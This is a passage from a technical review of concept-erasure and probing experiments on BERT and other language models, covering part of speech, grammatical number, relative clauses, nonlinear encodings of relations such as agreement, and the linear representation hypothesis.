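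| Named-entity type | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

For coarse part of speech and named entities, the erasure did much more harm than the random deletion, and the correct label repaired it. BERT's output step therefore probably relies on both. (Accuracy can rise above the original 94% because the label is a useful hint in its own right. Appending it to unedited vectors also added three to four points.)

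The result for dependency labels is much weaker. INLP deleted 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, so random deletion was almost as harmful, and adding the correct label brought accuracy back to only 74%. With masked words, INLP made 820 deletions, more than a vector has entries. Accuracy fell to 4.67% after both INLP and random deletion, because neither left any information in the vectors.

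The kinds of errors BERT made are further evidence that it uses part of speech. When words were masked, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the erasure, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Across 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. A general loss of information would be less likely to cause this particular mistake.

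### The 2025 rerun

Barez and colleagues warn that imperfect erasure confounds the causal conclusions of amnesic probing, and this is a concern for INLP because it makes hundreds of deletions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with mean projection and LEACE alongside INLP. They covered dependency labels and both kinds of part-of-speech label, but could not obtain the data for the other three properties. The table shows word prediction accuracy after each erasure, with the random control in parentheses. The words were unmasked, and accuracy before erasure was again 94%.

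| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random deletion now did more harm than the erasure for two of the three properties. For fine-grained part of speech, this reverses the original finding. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP, such as the starting weights of its classifiers, which affect how many rounds it needs. Their run deleted 765 directions for this property, compared with 585 in the original. A result that depends on such details is not a good basis for claims about BERT.

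Mean projection and LEACE restore support for the conclusion that all three properties matter. They deleted at most 45 directions, the random controls lowered accuracy by less than half a point, and adding the correct label brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% in every case. The original study had no usable result for dependency labels with masked words. In that setting, erasing these labels lowered accuracy from 57% to 45% with mean projection and to 48% with LEACE, while the random controls stayed above 56%.

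But the effect sizes changed a great deal. Erasing dependency labels caused a loss of 87 points in the original study and 7 to 15 points with the newer methods. Erasing fine-grained part of speech now causes the largest loss of the three, at 23 to 29 points. The rerun therefore supports the original claim that BERT uses these properties, but not the original estimates of how much. It reports only a single run and did not retest the null result for phrase boundaries, where Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expected mean projection and LEACE to show no effect either.

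The dependency label is the only relational property of the six, but many dependency labels overlap heavily with parts of speech. The label for determiners, for example, applies almost only to words like "the" and "a". Erasing dependency labels may have harmed word prediction partly by removing part-of-speech information. The selectivity control can't rule this out, because adding the correct dependency label also restores most of that information.

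### Erased properties that return

The results so far concern the last layer. Elazar and colleagues also erased properties in earlier layers, ran the rest of BERT on the altered representations, and trained new linear probes on every later layer. They left out the two properties that required the most deletions.

With unmasked words, probes could largely recover coarse part of speech from layers after the erasure. They scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy after an erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below it after an erasure in the upper layers. Later layers may have rebuilt the property from information that linear classifiers miss. One plausible source is the word's identity, because a vector that still identifies the word "the" is enough to classify it as a determiner. The vector at MASK lacks this clue, and probes recovered part of speech much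 less well when words were masked. After an erasure in layer 2, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag.

The effect of an erasure also depends on the layer. Erasing phrase starts from BERT's last layer did not worsen word prediction, but erasing them from layers 5 and 7 worsened it slightly when the words were masked. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer use them by the last layer.

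Which layers appear to matter also depends on the method. *LEACE* repeated the single-layer experiment on unmasked words with 18 parts of speech. The LEACE method had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP, but after subtracting the effect of random deletions, they found the largest effect at layer 11, as with LEACE. Much of the damage that INLP did at layer 6 therefore probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

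Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer in turn to prevent linear recovery of the erased concept. *LEACE* tested it by removing part of speech, as labelled by an automatic tagger, from seven models that predict the next token: four Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and three LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion. Scrubbing raised the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text, where lower is better, from 0.69 to 1.73 in the smallest LLaMA model, from 0.62 to 1.96 in the largest, and from 0.62 to 3.20 in the largest Pythia model. Deleting the same number of random directions at every layer had no effect on the LLaMA models and hardly any on the larger Pythia models.

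These models clearly depend on something that scrubbing removes, but that may include more than part of speech. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than a baseline that uses only how common each token is, which needs 2.66 bits. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still beat that baseline by using the topic of the text. Some of the damage probably arises because later layers receive vectors unlike any in their training. The random control is a weak check on this, since random directions usually carry less of the variation between vectors than the directions that separate parts of speech.

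The choice of eraser also mattered here. The smallest LLaMA model needed 3.24 bits with SAL and 1.73 with LEACE, although both methods remove all linearly accessible information about part of speech. *LEACE* notes that an experimenter who had used only SAL would have overestimated the role of part of speech. The paper also calls for tests on narrower properties, with more specific measures of behaviour than overall prediction quality.

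### Grammatical number on its way from noun to verb

Subject-verb agreement offers such a measure. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues masked the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and counted how often the smaller BERT model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. They applied INLP to one layer at a time, either at the subject noun or at the MASK token, with separate classifiers for the two positions.

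At the subject noun, erasing number reduced agreement accuracy by 22 to 32 percentage points anywhere from the input vectors to layer 6. The loss was 9 points at layer 7, 4 at layer 8, and zero from layer 9 on. At MASK, by contrast, erasing number in layers 1 to 8 reduced accuracy by at most one point, while erasing it in layers 9, 10, 11 and 12 lowered it by 9, 29, 33 and 23 points. Beyond the input vectors, deleting the same number of random directions never reduced accuracy by more than one point.

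BERT would produce both patterns if it copied number from the noun to the verb's position and finished copying by about layer 8. By the middle layers, a linear probe can already read number at MASK almost perfectly, yet erasing it there does no harm, presumably because the next layers can copy it from the noun again. Unlike in the part-of-speech experiment, there is an obvious way for the model to recover the erased information without a nonlinear encoding.

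Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention, the mechanism through which each position takes in information from the others, to trace how information about number reaches the verb. Stopping MASK from attending to the subject lowered performance by only about 10 points, even across many layers. Stopping every position from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Most of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect.

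They also found that BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and verbs. Deleting the directions that INLP learned from verbs had no effect at the subject noun, and deleting those it learned from nouns had no effect at MASK. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together could decode number in both, and at MASK. But deleting the directions that INLP learned from this mixed set had little effect at MASK. So even a probe that classifies words perfectly can miss the directions that affect the model's predictions.

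Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result without probes. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and looked for directions associated with grammatical number. Removing the "plural" directions from the vector of a plural subject noun made the language model Pythia-70M produce singular verbs. Other directions associated with plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Results were similar in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

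The directions for "singular" had less effect than those for "plural", and Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model encodes singular mainly as the absence of plural. If they are right, deleting the plural directions to erase number produces a singular noun rather than a noun without number, and the correct prediction after the erasure is a singular verb.

In both studies, grammatical number is a label on one word. It is relational only at the MASK token, where it depends on which noun is the subject, and the interventions did not change which noun that was.

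### Relative clauses and the choice of subject

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* intervened on the choice of subject. It used AlterRep to make the vector at MASK look as if the verb belonged inside or outside the relative clause, without changing the number of either noun.

The experimenters fitted INLP to generated sentences, 4,800 for each of five types of relative clause, and labelled words as inside or outside the clause. To control for other differences, they paired sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" with counterparts such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that "book" appeared with both labels. They also put all verbs in the past tense, which looks the same in the singular and plural, so that the classifiers would not pick up the number of the verb.

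They tested agreement on 1,750 other sentences for each construction, with "is" and "are" as the candidates. They measured error as the wrong form's share of the total probability BERT gave to the two forms. Before the edits, the error averaged 8% in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. Making MASK look as if it were inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, because BERT already preferred the right form in 95% of the sentences and left little to correct. In the sentences BERT had got wrong, the opposite edit lowered the error by up to 16 points and made BERT prefer the right form in up to 30% of cases.

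The controls make it unlikely that the edits changed BERT's encoding of grammatical number as a side effect. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Very large edits (α = 8) caused some errors in the control sentences, but had much larger effects on the main test sentences. Directions fitted to one type of relative clause also worked on the others, though less well, so BERT's encoding of clause boundaries seems to be partly shared between types.

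The edits had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8 of the smaller BERT model and layers 12 to 17 of the 24 in the larger one. In the smaller model, linear probes could tell inside from outside with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the input vectors, so the information is present in many layers where changing it has no visible effect on agreement. The paper advises caution about such negative results because BERT's later layers are nonlinear.

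Being inside a relative clause is a relation between a word and a clause, but the experiment reduced it to a yes-or-no label on the word. That works because each test sentence has only one relative clause. For nested clauses, the paper suggests that the label could be the depth of nesting. But depth would not distinguish two clauses at the same level, such as those in "the skater the officers love and the coach the fans hate", so their verbs would get the same label although they have different subjects.

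### Word relations in inference models

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) examines hypernymy and related relations between nouns. It studies natural language inference with pairs of sentences that differ in one noun phrase. "I saw a laser" entails "I saw a device", because a laser is a kind of device. Negation reverses the direction, so "I did not see a device" entails "I did not see a laser". The correct answer therefore depends only on the lexical relation between the two phrases (narrower, broader or neither) and on monotonicity, which is whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of entailment.

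The study covered five inference models based on BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design. Each model computes its answer from one vector, that of a special token at the start of the input. Rozanova and colleagues labeled this vector for lexical relation and monotonicity, used INLP to erase that information from it, and passed the result to the classification head, which outputs the answer.

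One RoBERTa model with extra training on monotonicity answered 79.8% of the questions correctly. Linear probes on its vector identified the lexical relation with 80.6% accuracy before erasure and 40.2% after. For monotonicity, the figures were 87.7% and 41.4%. Yet neither erasure changed the model's accuracy by as much as 0.1 points. Erasing the combination of the two properties did not reduce it either, although together they determine the correct answer.

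Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer itself. Probe accuracy in the same model fell from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Model accuracy fell by 16.5 points in a second RoBERTa model with extra training and did not fall in RoBERTa without the extra training. The two BERT models showed no change either, but their results are uninformative because a probe could barely read the answer from their vectors even before the erasure.

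Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little. A property with two or three values takes up few directions, and a large vector may hold the same information many times over. They also note that deleting a few random directions never hurt performance, so the random control could not help interpret the result. But when Lasri and colleagues deleted only 17 to 70 of the 768 directions at the subject noun, agreement accuracy fell by as much as 32 points.

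Nonlinear encoding seems to me a more likely explanation than the paper suggests. The paper sets it aside on the grounds that the final classification layer is linear.

If the head were linear, its 78% accuracy on the edited vectors would mean that a linear classifier could still recover the answers from them, but the probes recovered almost nothing. Either INLP's classifiers missed some linearly encoded information, or the head is not linear. The classification head in the widely used Hugging Face version of RoBERTa has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it could have used information that INLP left behind.

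The study also introduced a reverse test, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP found. Adding back directions for the lexical relation, or for the combination of both properties, one round at a time raised accuracy much faster than adding back random directions. Directions for monotonicity showed no clear advantage. Unlike erasure, which tests whether the model needs certain directions, mnestic probing tests whether they are enough for the task. Directions can be enough without being needed when the vector holds other copies of the same information. The comparison with random directions is noisy, because as few as three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full vector.

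### Relations that fit on a single label

The table lists what each intervention targeted and how the researchers labelled it.

| Study | Target | Relational? | Form of the label | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues; Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | Dependency label | Yes | One of 41 values per word | Yes, but clear only with mean projection and LEACE |
| Elazar and colleagues; Dobrzeniecka and colleagues; *LEACE* | Part of speech | No | One tag per word | Yes |
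| Lasri and colleagues | Grammatical number | Only at MASK, where it is the subject's number | Singular or plural, per word | Yes, in different layers for noun and verb |
| *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* | Position inside or outside a relative clause | Yes | Yes or no, per word | Yes, in the middle layers |
| Rozanova and colleagues | Lexical relation between two noun phrases | Yes | One of three values, on one vector per sentence pair | None from erasure in the best-performing models; keeping only its directions preserved much of the accuracy |

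Linear methods can therefore work on some relations. INLP and LEACE take a set of vectors with a label for each, and they run the same way whether a label describes one word or a link between two. In all three relational cases, the researchers had reduced the relation to a label on one vector, and a linear classifier could predict that label from the vector.

The methods fail when the relation exists only in how two pieces of information combine. Suppose an experimenter joins the vectors of a subject and a verb, labels each pair "agrees" or "does not agree", and tries to erase the label. If singular and plural are equally common and each word's vector encodes only that word's number, the average joined vector is the same for both labels. The vectors then have no covariance with the label for LEACE to remove, so it returns them unchanged. INLP's first classifier performs at chance, so INLP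 stops before it deletes anything. The model's predictions don't change, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model does not use agreement.

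## Encodings a linear classifier cannot read

A linear intervention can miss a relation even when the vector contains enough information for a model to determine whether the relation holds. Subject-verb agreement illustrates why, and a version with only two numbers per vector can be worked through in full.

### Agreement as a product

Let a be +1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural noun, and let b encode the verb's number in the same way. Suppose the joined vector for a noun and a verb is (a, b), and all four combinations are equally common. The words agree when a and b have the same sign, so the product ab is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't.

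| Pair | a | b | ab | a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy locks | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| boy lock | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| boys locks | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| boys lock | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |

The pairs that agree are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the pairs that disagree are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so agreement is already linearly guarded and LEACE returns every vector unchanged.

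A linear rule can still classify three of the four pairs correctly. The last column of the table is a linear score, and if a positive score means "agrees", the only error is "boys lock". But the score for that pair is wrong by a wide margin, which convex losses penalize heavily. The average logistic loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for giving every pair a score of zero. No linear score can have an average loss below 0.69, because agreement is linearly guarded.

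A neural network can compute agreement with two hidden units, max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b), because they sum to |a + b|, and |a + b| − 1 equals ab for all four pairs. Each layer of the smaller BERT model applies a network with 3,072 hidden units to every token. Attention can also compare a and b when they are at different tokens, since an attention score is a weighted sum of products of entries from two vectors. The next layer of a model can therefore use a relation that a linear probe trained in the usual way predicts no better than chance.

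Linear erasure can still destroy information about agreement by removing one of its parts. Deleting the noun's number, a, turns (a, b) into (0, b), which contains no information about agreement. But the model may also need the noun's number for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "they" in the next sentence. If predictions get worse, the experimenter can't tell whether losing the agreement information or losing the noun's number caused it.

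Nonlinear methods cannot avoid this cost either. Here a and b carry one bit of information each, and anyone who knows both also knows ab. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information that an edited vector V contains about the pair is

I(V; a, b) = I(V; ab) + I(V; a | ab)

Completely erasing agreement makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed one bit, so at least one of the original two bits is lost. Flipping agreement has a similar drawback because the experimenter must change the number of exactly one word and has to choose which.

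If an earlier layer has instead computed the product and stored it, the vector is (a, b, ab). The class means are then (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and LEACE deletes the third entry and leaves the other two unchanged. If the output changes, later layers were using the stored product; otherwise, they may have recomputed it from a and b.

### What a null result leaves open

An intervention that leaves every vector unchanged gives the same null result whether the model uses agreement for every prediction or for none. By itself, a null result from a linear intervention could therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the property or that the intervention didn't change the property's encoding.

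Most null results are less extreme. Erasing the linearly accessible information about phrase starts from BERT's last layer changed the vectors but did not damage word predictions, which is fairly good evidence that BERT's output step does not depend on that information. But the output step contains a nonlinear layer, so it could still have used any information about phrase starts that the erasure left behind.

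If an erasure clearly does more harm than the random control, the edit changed something the model used, though not necessarily the intended property.

One simple check on a null result is to measure how far LEACE moved the vectors. If it barely changed them, the experiment hardly tested whether the model uses the property. Another check is to train a nonlinear probe on the edited vectors and see whether it can still predict the property.

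*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares linear probes with small neural networks to infer whether models encode inflection, such as plural or past tense, linearly or nonlinearly. This comparison is reasonable for a property of one word but less useful for relations. On the four pairs above, the neural network would outperform the linear probe even if the model had never computed agreement, because the network can multiply a and b itself.

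### When an erased property comes back

Elazar and colleagues found that linear probes could often recover part of speech a few layers after it was erased. A nonlinear encoding at the same token would explain this, but so would a linear copy that INLP missed, or attention restoring the property from other tokens.

The recovered part-of-speech information most likely came from the word's own vector, because recovery was much weaker for masked words, even though they had the same neighbours. Other tokens better explain the recovery of grammatical number at MASK, because the subject noun still encoded it.

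After linear erasure, a word's vector may still reveal its part of speech because it identifies the word, even without a special encoding of part of speech. Suppose a language has two nouns, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two verbs, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two classes have the same mean, so part of speech is linearly guarded, but each word still has its own point. A later layer that can identify the word can therefore recover its part of speech. These are the same four points as in the agreement example, so linear erasure can itself produce an encoding that linear probes fail to read.

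A model can also have several ways of computing the same answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They found three mechanisms:

- a positional mechanism, which retrieves the person in the second clause because "pie" is in the second clause;
- a lexical mechanism, which retrieves the person that the text pairs with "pie";
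- a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer that an earlier layer has already set to "Ann".

All three mechanisms give "Ann" in this sentence, so disabling one might not change the answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions, replacing the vector at the last token with the vector from a different text. They designed pairs of texts so that each mechanism would give a different answer after the replacement.

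All nine models tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mix of the three mechanisms. In texts with 20 groups of three related items each, the positional mechanism dominated near the beginning and the end, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's answers. A combination of all three mechanisms predicted the models' output distributions with 95% agreement. An experimenter who erased only the clause's position could easily underestimate how much a model uses it, even if position were encoded perfectly linearly.

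Redundancy is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as nonlinear encoding when an erased property returns or erasing it has no effect. Editing all tokens at once, or every layer in turn, makes redundancy less likely. If the model still behaves as before, it becomes more likely that the model encodes the property nonlinearly, but also that it doesn't use the property at all.

### The linear representation hypothesis

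How much nonlinear encoding matters depends on how common it is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *LEACE* cites evidence for this hypothesis in suggesting that erasing concepts from deep networks may not require nonlinear methods.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that used the term, up from two in 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods and do not test it. Testing it is difficult partly because it has two versions. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, that models represent all features linearly. The weak version, that they represent some features linearly, is almost impossible to refute because one can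 always say that a counterexample was not one of those features.

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that researchers can test one case at a time. A feature y is linearly represented in a given model, at a given layer and on a given distribution of inputs, if some matrix W and constant vector b satisfy

E[ℓ(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

Here ℓ is a loss function and ε is the maximum loss the experimenter will tolerate. They treat causal use as a separate claim, which requires an intervention that produces the expected change in output.

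In the agreement example, whether agreement counts as linearly represented depends on the choice of loss and tolerance. If ℓ counts classification errors, agreement is linearly represented at a tolerance of 25% but not at 20%. If ℓ is logistic loss, a linear classifier does no better than a constant prediction, so agreement is linearly represented only at a tolerance that a constant prediction would also meet.

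There are reasons to expect linear encodings to be common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that much of a network consists of affine maps, which can easily read and change features that lie along a direction. Linear probes find such directions for features such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and moving a vector along them reliably changes the model's behaviour. But the paper calls the strong version of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

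Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the output scores, while linear probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle layers. They regard this mismatch as an open problem.

Language models encode grammatical number almost linearly. Linear erasure removes most of the information about a verb's number, even as measured by the model's own distribution over words rather than by a probe's performance. This fits the results on BERT, where deleting a few dozen directions at the subject noun was enough to disrupt agreement. But number is a property of a single word, and models may encode relations differently.

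### Othello and the choice of label

A property can look nonlinear because the experimenter has chosen the wrong label for it. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from the model's vectors much better than linear probes could, so the encoding seemed clearly nonlinear.

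Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the encoding was linear after all. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes scored between 62% and 75% when the labels were "black" and "white", and 99% in the fourth layer when the labels were "mine" and "yours". "Mine" refers to the discs of the player about to move, and "yours" to the opponent's.

Colour has the same structure as agreement. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black when mt = +1 and white when mt = −1. If a model encodes m and t in separate directions, a linear eraser for colour removes almost nothing, even though the legal moves depend on who owns each disc. A linear eraser for m ("mine" versus "yours") would remove the ownership information the model encodes.

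An experimenter can look for such a case by holding one variable fixed. If Black always moves next, colour and ownership are the same, so a linear probe for colour should now succeed. The same test is less helpful for noun-verb pairs. If every noun is singular, agreement becomes linearly accessible only because it now matches the verb's number, so the test doesn't reveal an encoding of the relation itself.

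### Products that become linearly accessible

The agreement example assumes that a vector encodes a and b but nothing that depends on both, which may not be true of trained language models. Marks reported in 2024 that linear probes could often read the exclusive or (XOR) of two features. XOR is true when exactly one of the features is present. If the features are coded as +1 and −1, XOR is the negative of their product.

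One of these experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and about 3,000 statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements contained "not", and half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe on the vector at the final full stop could predict almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although there is no obvious reason for a model to compute this. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probe did no better than 75%, which a line can reach by classifying three of the four combinations of name and "not" correctly.

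The finding may not be general. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter reported that probes on a different model scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. Another reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

Interference between features is one proposed explanation. If the same attention heads or hidden units help to compute two features, the vector for one feature may shift slightly when the other is present. The representation would then be roughly

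h = au + bv + (ab)w

where u, v and w are directions and w is much shorter than the other two. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network with a similar property. Linear classifiers can read both a feature and an XOR from it, but the XOR requires larger weights, so a probe that penalizes large weights is likely to prefer the plain feature.

A faint linear trace of a relation can make a null result more misleading. LEACE would find and delete w, and a new logistic probe would then fail to detect the relation. An experimenter who took this as proof that the erasure worked would be mistaken, because a and b would still be in the vector and the next layer could multiply them again. If the model's behaviour did not change, that would show only that the behaviour didn't depend on the small component along w.

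### Magnitudes and circles

A linear edit can also fail by removing too much. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single vector.

The smallest networks stored each symbol along the same direction at every position and encoded the position by the size of the symbol's contribution. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution, and can then read the next symbol.

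For example, suppose a network stores two symbols x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, as the single number h = x₁ + 0.1x₂. Then h can be 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1. The sign of h gives x₁, and subtracting x₁ from h leaves 0.1x₂, whose sign gives x₂. But no single threshold on h can read x₂ with more than 75% accuracy. Since x₂ has a small covariance with h, a linear eraser for x₂ will delete the only dimension, which removes x₁ as well.

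To find out how each network stored the sequence, Csordás and colleagues tried to change the stored symbols. Edits that treated each position as a separate linear subspace worked in 0% of cases for networks with 48 or 64 entries in their vector, 91% for those with 512, and 100% for those with 1,024. Edits designed for onion representations worked in 83% and 87% of cases in the two smallest networks.

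The onion edits also worked in at least 94% of cases in the two largest networks, where linear edits worked too. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the encoding the intervention assumes.

Probes with hidden layers also failed on the 64-entry networks. Only probes that removed the symbols one at a time could decode the sequence. A nonlinear probe can therefore still fail to decode a nonlinear encoding if it cannot learn the right computation.

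Onion representations refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but they provide little evidence of how often language models depart from it. The networks were tiny, the task was artificial, and larger networks learned linear solutions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that having to store many features in limited space could produce similar encodings in transformers, but did not test this.

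*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) distinguishes between representing features linearly and accessing them linearly. In the one-dimensional example, h is a weighted sum of the two symbols, so the representation is linear in the first sense. But the symbols share a direction, and no linear classifier can separate them reliably.

Circular features are a weaker kind of counterexample. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. If d numbers the days from 0 to 6, each day is at

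(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

A plane, which is a linear subspace, captures the day of the week, though no single direction does. LEACE would delete both of the plane's dimensions, because the seven class means span it. An experimenter can change one day to another by rotating the vector within the plane. When Engels and colleagues intervened along the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" changed predictably.

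Relations between two days are harder to edit. Suppose the input joins the vectors of two days, x and y, and the label is "y is the day after x". If all days are equally common, x and y each average to zero both among the pairs that satisfy the relation and among those that don't. As with agreement, the relation is therefore linearly guarded even though its parts are linearly accessible.

### Two meanings of a linear relation

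Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple maps can approximate how language models retrieve some facts. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the map for a relation R, such as "capital city of", as

f_R(s) = W_R s + b_R

where s is the vector for a subject such as "Paris" and the output approximates the vector for the object, "France". *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that such maps also work well for relations between forms of a word, although the model's own computation is highly nonlinear.

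Lee and colleagues report that the map works for some facts, such as the capital of a country, but fails for others, such as the chief executive of a company, even though the models had learned both kinds. Merullo and colleagues later found that linear maps tend to emerge when the subject and object often occur together in the training data. This is a correlation, and other differences between common and rare facts could contribute to it.

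A subject's vector may encode a fact linearly even when a map that approximates the model's own computation fails to recover that fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) skips this approximation and predicts the answer's output direction directly from the subject's vector. It finds this feasible, though the signal is much weaker in the input vectors than in the middle and later layers.

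Even when such a map works perfectly, a linear classifier may be unable to tell whether a pair of words satisfies the relation. To check a pair with vectors s and o, one would compare o with the map's output:

‖o − W_R s − b_R‖²

Expanding this square gives products of entries from s and o, which a linear classifier on the joined vectors can't compute. Agreement is the simplest case. In a grammatical sentence b = a, so the best map from noun number to verb number copies it. But the label "agrees" is linearly guarded across the four pairs of noun and verb number. So even when there is evidence that a relation is linear in Hernandez and colleagues' sense, INLP or LEACE may be unable to erase it.

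An experimenter could instead label only the subject, using each capital's country as the label for its vector, and then apply LEACE. But since each country has one capital, equalizing the class means would give every capital the same average vector. This would remove most of what distinguishes Paris from Tokyo, along with their countries. The approach makes more sense for relations in which many subjects share an object, such as the continent of a country.

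The evidence on hypernymy is also mixed. Lee and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues that found linear representations of hypernyms in the last layer of LLaMA 3 8B. Part of the evidence is that certain vectors are nearly at right angles, such as the vector for "animal" and the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". But even random vectors are nearly at right angles when they have thousands of entries, so Lee and colleagues conclude that part of the result is close to trivial.

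Other researchers test for products directly instead of relying on a linear classifier. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compares three kinds of probe for relations among 1,250 entities: an affine map from subject to object, a constant shift between them, and a bilinear probe, which scores the pair with a matrix. The paper links bilinear structure to models that avoid the reversal curse, which is the failure to infer "B is the child of A" after learning "A is the parent of B".

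### Binding words to roles and entities

Sentences require a model to keep track of which word goes with which role. A plain sum of word vectors would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each word vector, called a filler, by a vector for its role:

h = W vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, and fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ consists of every product of an entry of fᵢ and an entry of rᵢ. The matrix W and the constant b map the result to the network's coordinates.

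A linear probe can read the binding even though it uses products. If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying the sum by u returns the filler of the subject role. The role vectors are fixed, so u can be part of the probe's weights. Agreement is different because both factors, a and b, vary between sentences.

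Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested how well this formula fits models' representations of sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90% of the variance in three models built to produce text embeddings and over 60% in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in all six models. But every sentence had the same structure, so the experiment doesn't show whether the roles stay in the same directions in more varied text.

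In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts that give several facts about each of several people. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The researchers numbered the people and the relations in the order the text introduces them, then gave each place the number of its person and the number of its relation. "Berlin" gets (2, 2) because Jose is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation.

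In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a linear regression with only two to five components predicted both numbers almost perfectly from the vector at the place name. The vectors formed a rough grid, with the person along one axis and the relation along the other.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether the models use this grid. They asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which a model can answer only by identifying the relation between the example pair. Moving the example's vector one step along the relation axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer under the new relation. Disturbing the vectors along the grid reduced accuracy, while doing so along random directions had little effect.

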